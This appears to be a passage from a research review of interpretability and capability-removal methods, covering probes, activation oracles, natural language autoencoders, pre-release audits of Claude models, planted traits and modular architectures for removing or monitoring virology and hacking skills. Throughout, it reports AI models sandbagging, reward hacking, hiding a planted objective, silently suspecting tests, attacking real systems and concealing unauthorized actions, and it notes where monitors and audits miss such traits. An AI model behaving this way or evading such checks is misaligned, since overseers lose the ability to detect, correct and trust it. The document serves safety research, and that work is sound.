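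In another 15 runs, Tan and colleagues used a lock that altered the activations throughout a band of layers, and no edit to a single layer undid it. They could still restore full performance by inserting the keys and values that the attention heads compute from the password. This insertion affects every layer. A wrong password worked almost perfectly if it had the same format. Both methods need some knowledge of what makes the model behave honestly, which an outside inspector may not have.

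### Probes for reward hacking

Probes have had more success with reward hacking, which is earning credit for a task through a shortcut that its designers didn't intend, such as finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) examined three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests of AI agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. These rates include reasoning about hidden tests and reciting solutions from memory, so they don't mean that the models usually broke into anything.

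Goodfire found the direction for its probes by difference in means, using simple, artificial examples of code. To check what the direction represented, the researchers searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One described computer processors designed to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use, and another described an image-processing system that hid information in its output to cheat later. Neither passage is code, so the direction probably represents something like gaming a measure in general. The probes also worked well beyond their training data, and they detected cases that a second language model missed when it read the agents' written reasoning.

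*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) offers further evidence for the same conclusion. It derived its steering directions from coding agents and steered a model only when its activations moved too far along those directions. This also reduced reward hacking in tasks written in ordinary language.

Probes don't always improve on simpler checks. In *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a small model learned to exploit a planted bug in the program that checked its arithmetic. Probes detected this almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the output, because the model learned only obvious tricks. Probes should be most valuable when the output looks normal. False alarms are also less of a problem when reward hacking is this common. If half of all attempts involve it, 90% of the alarms from the detector in the earlier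 example are correct.

### Probes compared with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds features without labels, but it seems to be less accurate than a probe trained on labels when those are available. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) compared the two methods on artificial activations whose features were known exactly. Probes had an F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected, of 0.974, and the best autoencoder scored about 0.88. The probes had plenty of training data and only had to detect the 4,096 most common features, so the gap might be smaller for rare ones.

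Some earlier results had seemed to favour autoencoders on real language models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, attributes part of that advantage to the choice of comparison. An autoencoder could look better than an ordinary probe when researchers combined the autoencoder's features across a whole text, but the advantage shrank when the probe could also combine information from many tokens.

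*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) examines a model trained on data from a neutrino detector. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, predicted errors in the reconstructed direction of a particle. It scored a random positive case above a random negative one 92.5% of the time. No individual autoencoder feature passed the study's tests for the same property, so an inspector who read the features one at a time would have missed this information.

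A probe is therefore usually the better detector for a known danger with labelled examples. An autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, because an inspector can read through its features to decide what to label.

### Abilities that leave nothing to read

Goodfire's probes read a model's activations while it is cheating. A hidden capability is harder to detect because the model isn't using it. Whether the capability leaves a trace depends on where the model suppresses it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku withheld answers to multiple-choice questions, it still represented which option was right, so a probe could have found the answer. But if suppression begins early enough, the model may never work out the answer.

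Tan and colleagues' results suggest that this can happen. When they reset one coordinate partway through a model, the remaining layers produced the right answer. Those layers could do this all along, but they may have computed only the wrong answer while the model was sandbagging.

A probe might still detect the act of hiding, as it did with Cedar but not with Oak. While Oak is writing an essay, there may be no hiding to detect and no trace of its hacking skill. An inspector first has to get the model to use the ability, for example by training it on a correct demonstration. Once that works, the model's test score shows the ability without a probe.

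## Planted traits and tools that describe activations in words

A probe needs labeled training examples and can only detect the property they illustrate. Some newer tools avoid this by having a language model describe activations in words. They take in a whole activation vector, so the inspector doesn't have to decide beforehand whether to look for neurons, features or pieces of the weights. Researchers mostly test these tools on model organisms, which are models with planted traits. A large comparison in 2026 showed that how researchers plant a trait strongly affects how easy it is to find.

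### Questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The activation replaces the embedding of a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt. A question follows, such as what language the text is in, and the oracle answers in ordinary words. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presents oracles as general-purpose explainers. It describes testing them on uncovering harmful tendencies introduced by fine-tuning, a task very unlike their training.

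Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses conversations in which an early instruction determines what happens later. In one of them, a user asks the assistant to build a paradox about quantum mechanics into its next reply. The oracle receives an activation from this conversation and learns to answer that the assistant engages the user with such paradoxes. It helps to first train the oracle on a simpler task, reproducing up to 50 of the tokens that came before a given activation.

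Early results looked good. Karvonen and colleagues used oracles to recover a secret word from models that had learned to give clues about it, as Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *The Model Organism Lottery*. But an oracle's answers also depend on the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded their questions slightly, scores moved by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about making brand names memorable. A question hints at what the inspector suspects, so the oracle can guess a plausible answer without using the activation. The inspector also has to think of the question.

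### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A natural language autoencoder needs no questions. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that a short text takes the place of the list of active features. It consists of two language models, a verbaliser that turns an activation into text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under inspection, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activations come from. Training works as follows:

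1. Record an activation vector h at the chosen layer and scale it to length 1.
2. Insert h into the verbaliser's prompt in place of a token. The verbaliser writes a description, z, of a few short paragraphs.
3. Give only z to the reconstructor, which produces a vector ĥ.
4. Adjust both models to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction.

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. Researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

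FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

The two models could invent a private code, because this objective doesn't require the text to be readable or even to be about the activation in any ordinary sense. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the source texts, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They also added a penalty that keeps the verbaliser close to ordinary language. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs ended in garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

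The researchers checked whether the descriptions relied on a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. They also tested whether the descriptions contained facts that the activations should encode, such as a user's occupation. Scores on five such tests rose during training for three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five, so these tests mainly show that training improves the descriptions.

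Editing a description gives better evidence that it reflects something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two vectors. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering succeeded only about half the time.

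That edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely, a problem that another experiment avoids. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a steering vector that made odd answers much more common, with a larger effect than a random vector had. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it seems to have changed something the model was using to choose. However, the model's preference for even numbers was fragile and did not appear through Anthropic's public interface.

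The training objective also affects which parts of an activation the verbaliser describes, because describing whatever accounts for most of the variation reduces the error most. Suppose a planted trait adds a component of length 0.1 to an activation of length 1, at right angles to everything else. Leaving it out of the description adds only 0.01 to the squared error, so training does little to make the verbaliser mention it. Even a good autoencoder leaves 20–40% of the variation unexplained, and a faint trait could easily fall within that part.

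### Invented details

A substantial share of the statements in the descriptions are false, and that share stays roughly the same throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage did not mention. Such errors are usually related to the passage's subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more often true than names, quotations or other details, and that true statements were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true statement also tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern was too noisy to determine whether an individual statement was true.

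These checks cover statements about the text, which anyone can compare with the original, but nobody can check a statement about what the model was thinking in this way. The verbaliser is a complete language model, so it may infer more than the activation contains and describe its own conclusion. The most complex maps in interchange interventions had the same problem, because they could pass a test by doing the calculation themselves. A linear probe is much less able to do this.

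A model may also be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a planted backdoor may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other methods can detect it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is possible in theory to plant behaviour that no efficient inspection can find.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. In one case where it replied in Russian, the autoencoders' descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the first plausible clue in the prompt, the word "vodka". The model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was changed to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The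 team then suspected a fault in the training data, and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this account by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem. References to deception appeared only where the model wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone.

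The team also looked for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if the description of the activations at any of those tokens referred to a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never expressed suspicion in its written output.

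Nobody can observe the model's beliefs directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. Steering the model towards the idea of being tested raised the measure in all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Making prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

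The measure missed some clear cases. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions indicated, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. A topic can be missing from the descriptions even while the model is thinking about it, so an inspector can't conclude much from its absence. Reading more descriptions takes a lot of work, since each is about 500 tokens long. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce about five million tokens of text.

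### A planted objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The same researchers tested the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden objective. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during training). The biases ranged from liking chocolate in recipes to disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide why it did. An AI auditor built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting errors in reward models.

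Auditors with a natural language autoencoder could do this without access to the model's training data, which they could not do reliably with earlier tools. The auditor typically noticed an odd habit, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and then found descriptions that linked it to known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders had features for individual biases but not for the idea that connected them, and they did not reliably help the auditor in any condition. However, the language descriptions did not significantly increase the number of individual biases the auditor found.

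This success depended on the choice of layer. The researchers used one just before the middle of the model, where an earlier study had located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model described individual biases but not reward models. An auditor without that earlier study might have picked the later layer and missed the objective.

It is also unclear whether the information came from the activations. The verbaliser began as a copy of the planted model, so its weights already contained the invented study. It may have drawn on those weights to describe the study when an activation represented a related subject. This hardly matters for an audit, because the descriptions reveal the secret either way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as the training bringing out the model's latent knowledge. But because the source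 is unclear, the descriptions cannot show where in the network the objective was or how many components carried it.

### Comparing a model with its original

When an inspector has both a fine-tuned model and the model it came from, they can study only what changed. One method runs both models on the same texts and averages the difference in their activations at one layer:

d = average of (h_tuned − h_original)

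The inspector then adds a multiple of d to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes about something else. According to Szablewski and colleagues, Minder and colleagues found that the resulting text is often enough to identify the planted trait. Training on a narrow subject apparently leaves a trace even when the model processes unrelated text.

Another method compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original. This is possible because fine-tuning changes the weights but keeps the layout. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons this way in models with planted backdoors and in models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful material leads to broad misbehaviour. A model trained on bad medical advice may also give harmful replies to people who only mention that they are bored. They used the comparison to find the neurons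 behind each trained behaviour and to build auditing methods that work from the weights.

They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that the neurons acquired in pretraining, the original training on large amounts of text. If so, an inspector could use descriptions of the original model's neurons to understand what the changed ones do. This reuse may also explain why planted behaviour can be easy to locate but involve much of the model, since fine-tuning has to change only how the model uses functions it already has.

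A fine-tuning change can be extremely small and still cause broad misbehaviour. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-one adapter, which adds one rank-one matrix to the model's existing weights. Like a VPD subcomponent, this matrix reads one direction, v, and writes another, u:

new output = Wx + (v · x)u

If W is a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, it contains 25 million numbers, but u and v together contain only 10,000. Turner and colleagues also produced the effect in models with half a billion parameters, where earlier work had used 32 billion. 99% of their models' answers were coherent, up from 67%.

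One direction was therefore enough to carry the trained change, but this does not show that ordinary fine-tuning concentrates a change as much. The knowledge a model needs to give harmful advice on many subjects must come from the rest of the network, because 10,000 numbers cannot hold all of it. Similarly, a single direction in some password-locked models controlled whether they showed an ability stored elsewhere.

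Comparison therefore works better for dispositions that fine-tuning introduced than for capabilities the model already had. If a model learned virology during pretraining, both versions contain that knowledge, and it largely cancels out in the difference between them. The inspector also needs the original model, as with unlearned models.

### Three harmless traits, planted in seven ways

Szablewski and colleagues examined how much the success of such tools depends on the way researchers plant a trait. They trained 61 models with about one billion parameters each, based on OLMo 2 or Gemma 3. Each model had one of three harmless traits: it believed eight false facts about baking cakes, preferred Italian food, or mentioned submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used four kinds of training material:

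- Example conversations in which the model shows the trait.
- Invented documents, such as news articles and advertisements, that convey the trait indirectly.
- Pairs of answers, with the one showing the trait marked as better. The training method for such pairs is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO.
- The answer pairs from OLMo's own training, with some of them changed or new ones added to introduce the trait. The researchers then repeated that stage of training with the altered data.

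The last of these, integrated DPO, most resembles how a trait might arise in ordinary training. The other three train a finished model further. The researchers used each of those three with and without an equal amount of unrelated material, which makes seven methods in all.

A trait that shows up more often in a model's behaviour might also be easier to find inside it. The team therefore adjusted the training until the models with a given trait showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. Almost all of them came within six percentage points of the integrated version. On other prompts, the trait appeared in 0.14% of answers on average. A language model that read only the models' ordinary outputs could seldom guess the trait, except in OLMo models that had learned about submarines from documents. The team left submarine models trained on documents out of the main comparison.

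They then tried four inspection tools: activation oracles, steering with the average difference, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The logit lens, a simpler forerunner of the Jacobian lens, multiplies an activation by the model's final output matrix without correcting for the later layers. In the main tests, they applied all four tools to differences between the planted model and its original. Sparse autoencoders produced too little valid signal for the main comparison.

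In the oracle test, a language model that had not been told the trait tried to identify it from the oracle's answers. The prompts were unrelated to the trait. Success varied widely even though the models behaved almost alike. Integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for the oracles and for steering with every trait and both base models. The logit lens, however, revealed the integrated preference for Italian food relatively easily.

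The researchers also trained 96 copies by distillation, in which a clean model learns from answers written by one that already has the trait. Each copy had a different base model from its teacher. This ruled out subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. One copy was incoherent, so they left it out. The copies showed their traits about as often as their teachers did, but the oracles found the traits much less often:

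| How the model got its trait | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, average | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Copied from a trained teacher, average | 16.3% |
| Copied from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Copied from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Copied from a teacher trained by DPO after release | 6.0% |
| Copied from a teacher trained by integrated DPO | 4.8% |

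Accuracy was 5 to 55 percentage points lower for the copies, across every trait and both base models. Steering and the two lenses showed similar declines on the copies the team tested with them. Copying from a teacher that had DPO after its normal training produces hard test cases with far less computation than repeating part of the original training.

Adding unrelated material had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons of OLMo models, it made the trait much harder for the oracles to find in two and much easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, had found that even a small amount of unrelated data reliably hid a trait. Submarine models trained on synthetic conversations and answers were harder to inspect than those trained on existing ones, although their behaviour matched.

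Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the variation. But the team checked this only for the false facts about cakes, which were hard to find anyway. The ranking of the methods sometimes changed with the base model, and it also changed when the tools had no original model for comparison. For Italian food, the oracles' results differed a lot between methods when the oracles had the original model, and hardly at all when they didn't.

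### Spread out, faint or inactive

The oracles' low scores on copied traits do not show that those traits involved more components. Szablewski and colleagues measured how often each tool found a trait, not how many neurons or directions carried it. A trait that is harder to find might be more distributed, leave a fainter trace, or be inactive on the inspected text. The prompts for the oracles and for steering were chosen to avoid the traits, and a model's interest in submarines may not be active while it discusses gardening. Models that behave alike on relevant prompts can still differ in the traces their traits leave on other text.

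A tool that uses average differences depends more on how strong and consistent a trait's trace is than on how many neurons share it, so involving more neurons would not in itself hide the trait. Suppose one trait shifts a single activation by 1, while another shifts 100 activations by 0.1 each. Both shifts have length 1, since √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, so steering might reveal both traits equally well. But if a trait shifts the activations one way on half of the texts and the opposite way by the same amount on the rest, the average difference is zero, even if only one neuron is involved.

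Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained traits are easier to find partly because their training data have an unnatural style. A copy learns from answers in its teacher's usual style, so it would not inherit the unnatural one. That would make the copied trait harder for the tools to detect without making it more distributed. It would also mean that detecting a by-product of fine-tuning helped tools succeed in some earlier tests, although they still had to identify the subject of the trait. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

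A better test would restore neurons to their original state until the trait disappears, then compare how many had to be restored for each training method. Shone and Dunlap's experiments on unlearning used a similar approach. All the planted models are public, so other researchers could run this test.

For now, the earlier successes are good evidence only about the models in which they occurred. The planted objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from documents that explicitly described reward-model biases and attributed them to a named study. An objective that developed gradually in ordinary training would probably have no such label inside the model. Szablewski and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, so it is unknown how well these would find copied or integrated traits. Their models were also much smaller than Claude, and preferring Italian food is far simpler than deceiving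 an auditor. They recommend testing each tool on many ways of planting the same trait. The failures may not generalize either, since a tool that misses a trait planted in one way may find it when researchers plant it differently.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models by breaking them into parts. The team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not reveal in its writing and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, along with basic research on how models think and generalise. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems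 a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

A model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the thinking happens internally, developers need ways to monitor activations as well as text.

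Investigators also have more work because AI systems, including Claude, have recently attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To explain such an incident, investigators often need to know what the model was thinking or what in its situation led it to act. They already have the conversation in which the incident happened, so they can look at activations from the moment the model used the relevant ability, without a full list of the model's parts.

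The change is less useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities before release, because a monitor can't detect a capability that the model isn't using. Lindsey does not present it as a way to do that.

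## Virology and cybersecurity modules that can be removed

An inspector examining a finished model has to search for capabilities wherever training put them. A developer can instead steer training so that a chosen capability forms in a known part of the network, then try to remove it by deleting that part. Researchers have tried this with virology and cybersecurity, among other subjects.

### Choosing where a network learns

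During training, backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the prediction error. These numbers make up the gradient, and training moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Normally any text can change any weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) restricted which weights each text could change by multiplying parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the text. A mask of 0 prevents the text from changing a part of the network, and a mask of 1 allows it. The network still uses all its parts to make the prediction.

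The labels don't have to cover all the relevant data. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues restricted the middle layers to learning through a single dimension of the residual stream wherever the next word was "California". Afterwards, that dimension also promoted "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the restriction had never applied to those words.

This effect is called absorption. Once a region has learned something about a subject, it helps predict related texts, which leaves less error for other regions to correct. Suppose that predicting a virology term requires a score of 10, and that the general part of the network supplies 4 and the virology neurons supply 5. The remaining error is 1, whereas without the virology neurons it would be 6. With a squared-error objective, an unlabelled text about viruses therefore changes the general part only a sixth as much.

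Cloud and colleagues also tried the method on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "PCR", and directed what the model learned from them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion damaged the whole model. After brief repair training on web text and retraining on two biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text. The virology knowledge was therefore partly localised, though the losses measured right after the deletion could not have shown this.

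### A core and four modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built the idea into the architecture. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds several small MLPs next to the ordinary MLP in each layer, which they call the core. The output of the layer is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the vector that enters the layer, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Ordinary models with expert modules learn a router that chooses among them. GRAM has no router, so labels on the text control the modules during training, and the operator controls them afterwards:

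1. Label each training text as general or as belonging to a special subject, such as virology.
2. On a batch of virology text, run the core and the virology module. Always update the module, but update the core and the other shared weights only some of the time (for half of such batches in the main experiment).
3. On a batch of general text, run and update the core. In a fifth of these batches, also run and update one randomly chosen module, so that the core learns to work with or without modules.
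4. After training, switch on the modules that a particular user may have and switch off or delete the rest.

Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations from one training run.

### Measuring loss in training time

Like the developers of VPD, Roland and colleagues convert each loss into the number of training steps that an ordinary model, trained on all the text, needed to reach it. They fit a curve to that model's loss after s steps,

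L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

and then read it backwards. The compute ratio is the number of steps that matches the new model's loss, divided by the number that matches the ordinary model's final loss. For example, if A is 8, s₀ is 0, α is 0.1 and the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps:

| Loss of the new model | Steps the ordinary model needed | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2.53 | 100,000 | 1 |
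| 2.71 | 50,000 | 0.5 |
| 3.18 | 10,000 | 0.1 |

An ideal method would give a ratio of at least 1 on everything the developer wants to keep and 0 on everything else. In practice, the ratio for a removed subject stays well above 0, because much of a virology paper is ordinary English and general science. A ratio of 0.6 does not mean that the model can do 60% of virology tasks.

### From alien encounters to nuclear physics

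Roland and colleagues started with a 26-million-parameter model and two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Four of the topics had their own modules. One test story began with a boy who wakes to a strange whirring outside his home. In the model's continuation, he found a small alien when the module for alien encounters was on, and saw tiny robots working in the fields when every module was off.

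They compared GRAM with two alternatives. Filtering trains a separate model for each combination of topics, leaving the unwanted texts out of the training data. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted topics. The last column gives the compute ratio after brief retraining on 128 passages from each removed topic.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics, after retraining |
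|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The unlearned model almost returned to normal, which fits the evidence that unlearning often hides knowledge. GRAM did about as well as filtering.

The main experiment trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language rare enough to stand in for a company's private code. One GRAM run closely matched five models trained on filtered data, using a fifth of the computation. Retraining on about half a million tokens from a removed subject again reversed most of the unlearning, but GRAM was much more resistant to this retraining.

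A simpler method that did equally well here is to train a model on general text only, freeze it, and then train a small adapter (a low-rank addition to the weights) for each special subject. Each capability is in a known place because the model learned it last. But when Roland and colleagues switched on all four adapters together, performance fell on every subject, whereas GRAM's modules worked together without loss.

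GRAM had a larger advantage when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues tested this at 400 million parameters by removing the labels from half of the training text. Filtering and the adapter method had to treat unlabelled text as general, so the shared weights learned the special subjects from it. GRAM ran and updated the whole network on this text and relied on absorption. With all four modules removed, its compute ratio on the special subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for each of the other two methods.

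Training data usually has missing and wrong labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant texts, but only 44% of the texts it flagged were relevant. Using it removed over 8% of the training data.

Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell for both GRAM and filtering, and so did the ratio after retraining. The second trend offers limited reassurance because every model was retrained on the same amount of text. That amount, half a million tokens, is about 22% of what the smallest model had seen on each special subject, but only 0.2% of what the largest had seen. An attacker with more text would recover more. The two largest sizes also had only one run each.

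Anthropic, whose researchers worked on GRAM with the company AE Studio, calls filtering a "blunt instrument" because each filtered model has one fixed set of capabilities. It also says that GRAM is preliminary and that its production models do not use it and may never do so.

### Biology in one head and 64 neurons

Shilov and colleagues had earlier developed selective gradient masking, which adds no modules but reserves some existing heads and neurons for the unwanted subject. Training on texts labelled as being about that subject changes only the reserved parts. On texts confidently labelled as harmless, the network runs without those parts, so it learns to work on such texts without them. All other texts train the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

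They tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia by reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for it. They measured the drop in performance as the share of an ordinary model's training that was in effect lost. A negative number means the model did better than the ordinary one.

| Method | General knowledge | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Biology |
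|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 5% | 38% | 99% |
| Filtering out biology | −10% | 7% | 95% |
| Filtering out biology and the related subjects | −15% | 67% | 96% |

Filtering improved general knowledge because other articles replaced the removed ones. Selective gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge, but by this measure the simplest filter removed 95% while reducing knowledge of medicine and chemistry much less. Shilov and colleagues argue that the remaining few per cent matter more in large models, which may learn a dangerous skill from very few examples.

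The removal was also hard to reverse. The model had to be trained on 92 million tokens of biology to return to the ordinary model's level, about the same as the filtered models (85 and 92 million). A version treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs activations, needed 13 million.

However, the model was poor at biology even before the reserved parts were deleted, with a shortfall of 85%. The method had mostly prevented the model from learning biology instead of collecting that knowledge in one place. A looser version, which let biology texts change some shared weights and reserved more neurons, reduced the shortfall to 30%. Deleting the reserved parts then raised it to 88%. This version would suit a developer who wants to give some users access to the model's biology knowledge, though deletion removes slightly less of that knowledge.

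### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

All these methods require training a model from the start. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried in October 2026 to move hazardous knowledge within finished models that already have expert modules:

1. Count how often the router chooses each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In each layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference, and weaken the originals.
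2. Continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the new experts. General text runs without them and changes only the original ones.
3. Meanwhile, penalise the router if it sends too little hazardous text to the new experts or too much general text.
4. Delete the new experts, then apply a light form of RMU to what remains.

They tested whether the result would survive further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions that excluded life-science material. The scores below are for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the WMDP questions, where guessing gives 25%.

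| Version of the model | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 57.6% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 43.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 28.2% |
| The same, after further training | 63.0% | 35.9% |
| RMU first, further training with the new experts attached, then deletion | 42.8% | 27.3% |
| RMU alone, after further training | 78.8% | 43.5% |

The new experts did carry some of the knowledge. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting them lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at about 79%. But Qwen3.5 without its new experts kept about two thirds of its original margin above guessing on the biology questions, so most of the knowledge they test was still available from the rest of the model.

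Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8% score, which a developer can achieve by keeping the new experts attached during further training and deleting them just before release. Someone who downloads the public model does not have those experts, so the 63.0% score better indicates what their own training would do. That score is almost exactly the same as before RMU. Since the further training left out life-science material, it probably uncovered knowledge that RMU had hidden in the remaining weights. Intern-S2 showed the same pattern, though Gemma 4 recovered less. The combination still held up much better than RMU alone.

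### Watching which modules a model uses

If a capability sits mainly in one module, activity in that module could also show when the model is using the capability. Cloud and colleagues suggested this in 2024. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (Watts and Sokol, November 2026) made it the purpose of a whole design, as a possible substitute for monitoring written reasoning.

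In this design, text first passes through a "commander", a stack of ordinary layers that includes labelled experts for skills such as long-term planning and deception. A router then sends each token to a general module or to specialist modules for subjects such as virology and hacking. A final stack of shared layers produces the output. A monitor records which experts and modules the router chooses.

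A virology module would also be active when a student asks about vaccines, so monitoring that module alone would cause many false alarms. Watts and Sokol would instead look for combinations, such as virology together with deception and planning to avoid detection. The system could respond by switching off the module, requiring permission for certain actions or passing the task to a weaker model. Watts and Sokol warn developers not to train a model against the monitor's alarms, because the model could learn to avoid setting them off.

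Nobody has tested this design. Watts and Sokol list the experiments it would need, starting with whether module activity shows that a model is using a skill when it writes no reasoning. Jin and colleagues' routing measurements are somewhat encouraging. After they moved the knowledge, the new experts received 65–76% of the routing weight on biology texts, 35–47% on cybersecurity texts and at most about 20% on general ones. But the measurements used ordinary texts, not cases in which a model was trying to hide what it was doing. Deception may also be harder to isolate than virology, because it appears throughout novels, history and accounts of games.

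GRAM would need changes to supply this signal. Its modules run whenever the operator has switched them on, so a monitor would have to measure how much each one contributes to the output.

### When the ability leaks into shared weights

Watts and Sokol name leakage as one limit of their proposal. If the shared weights also learn a dangerous skill, the model could use it without activating the labelled module.

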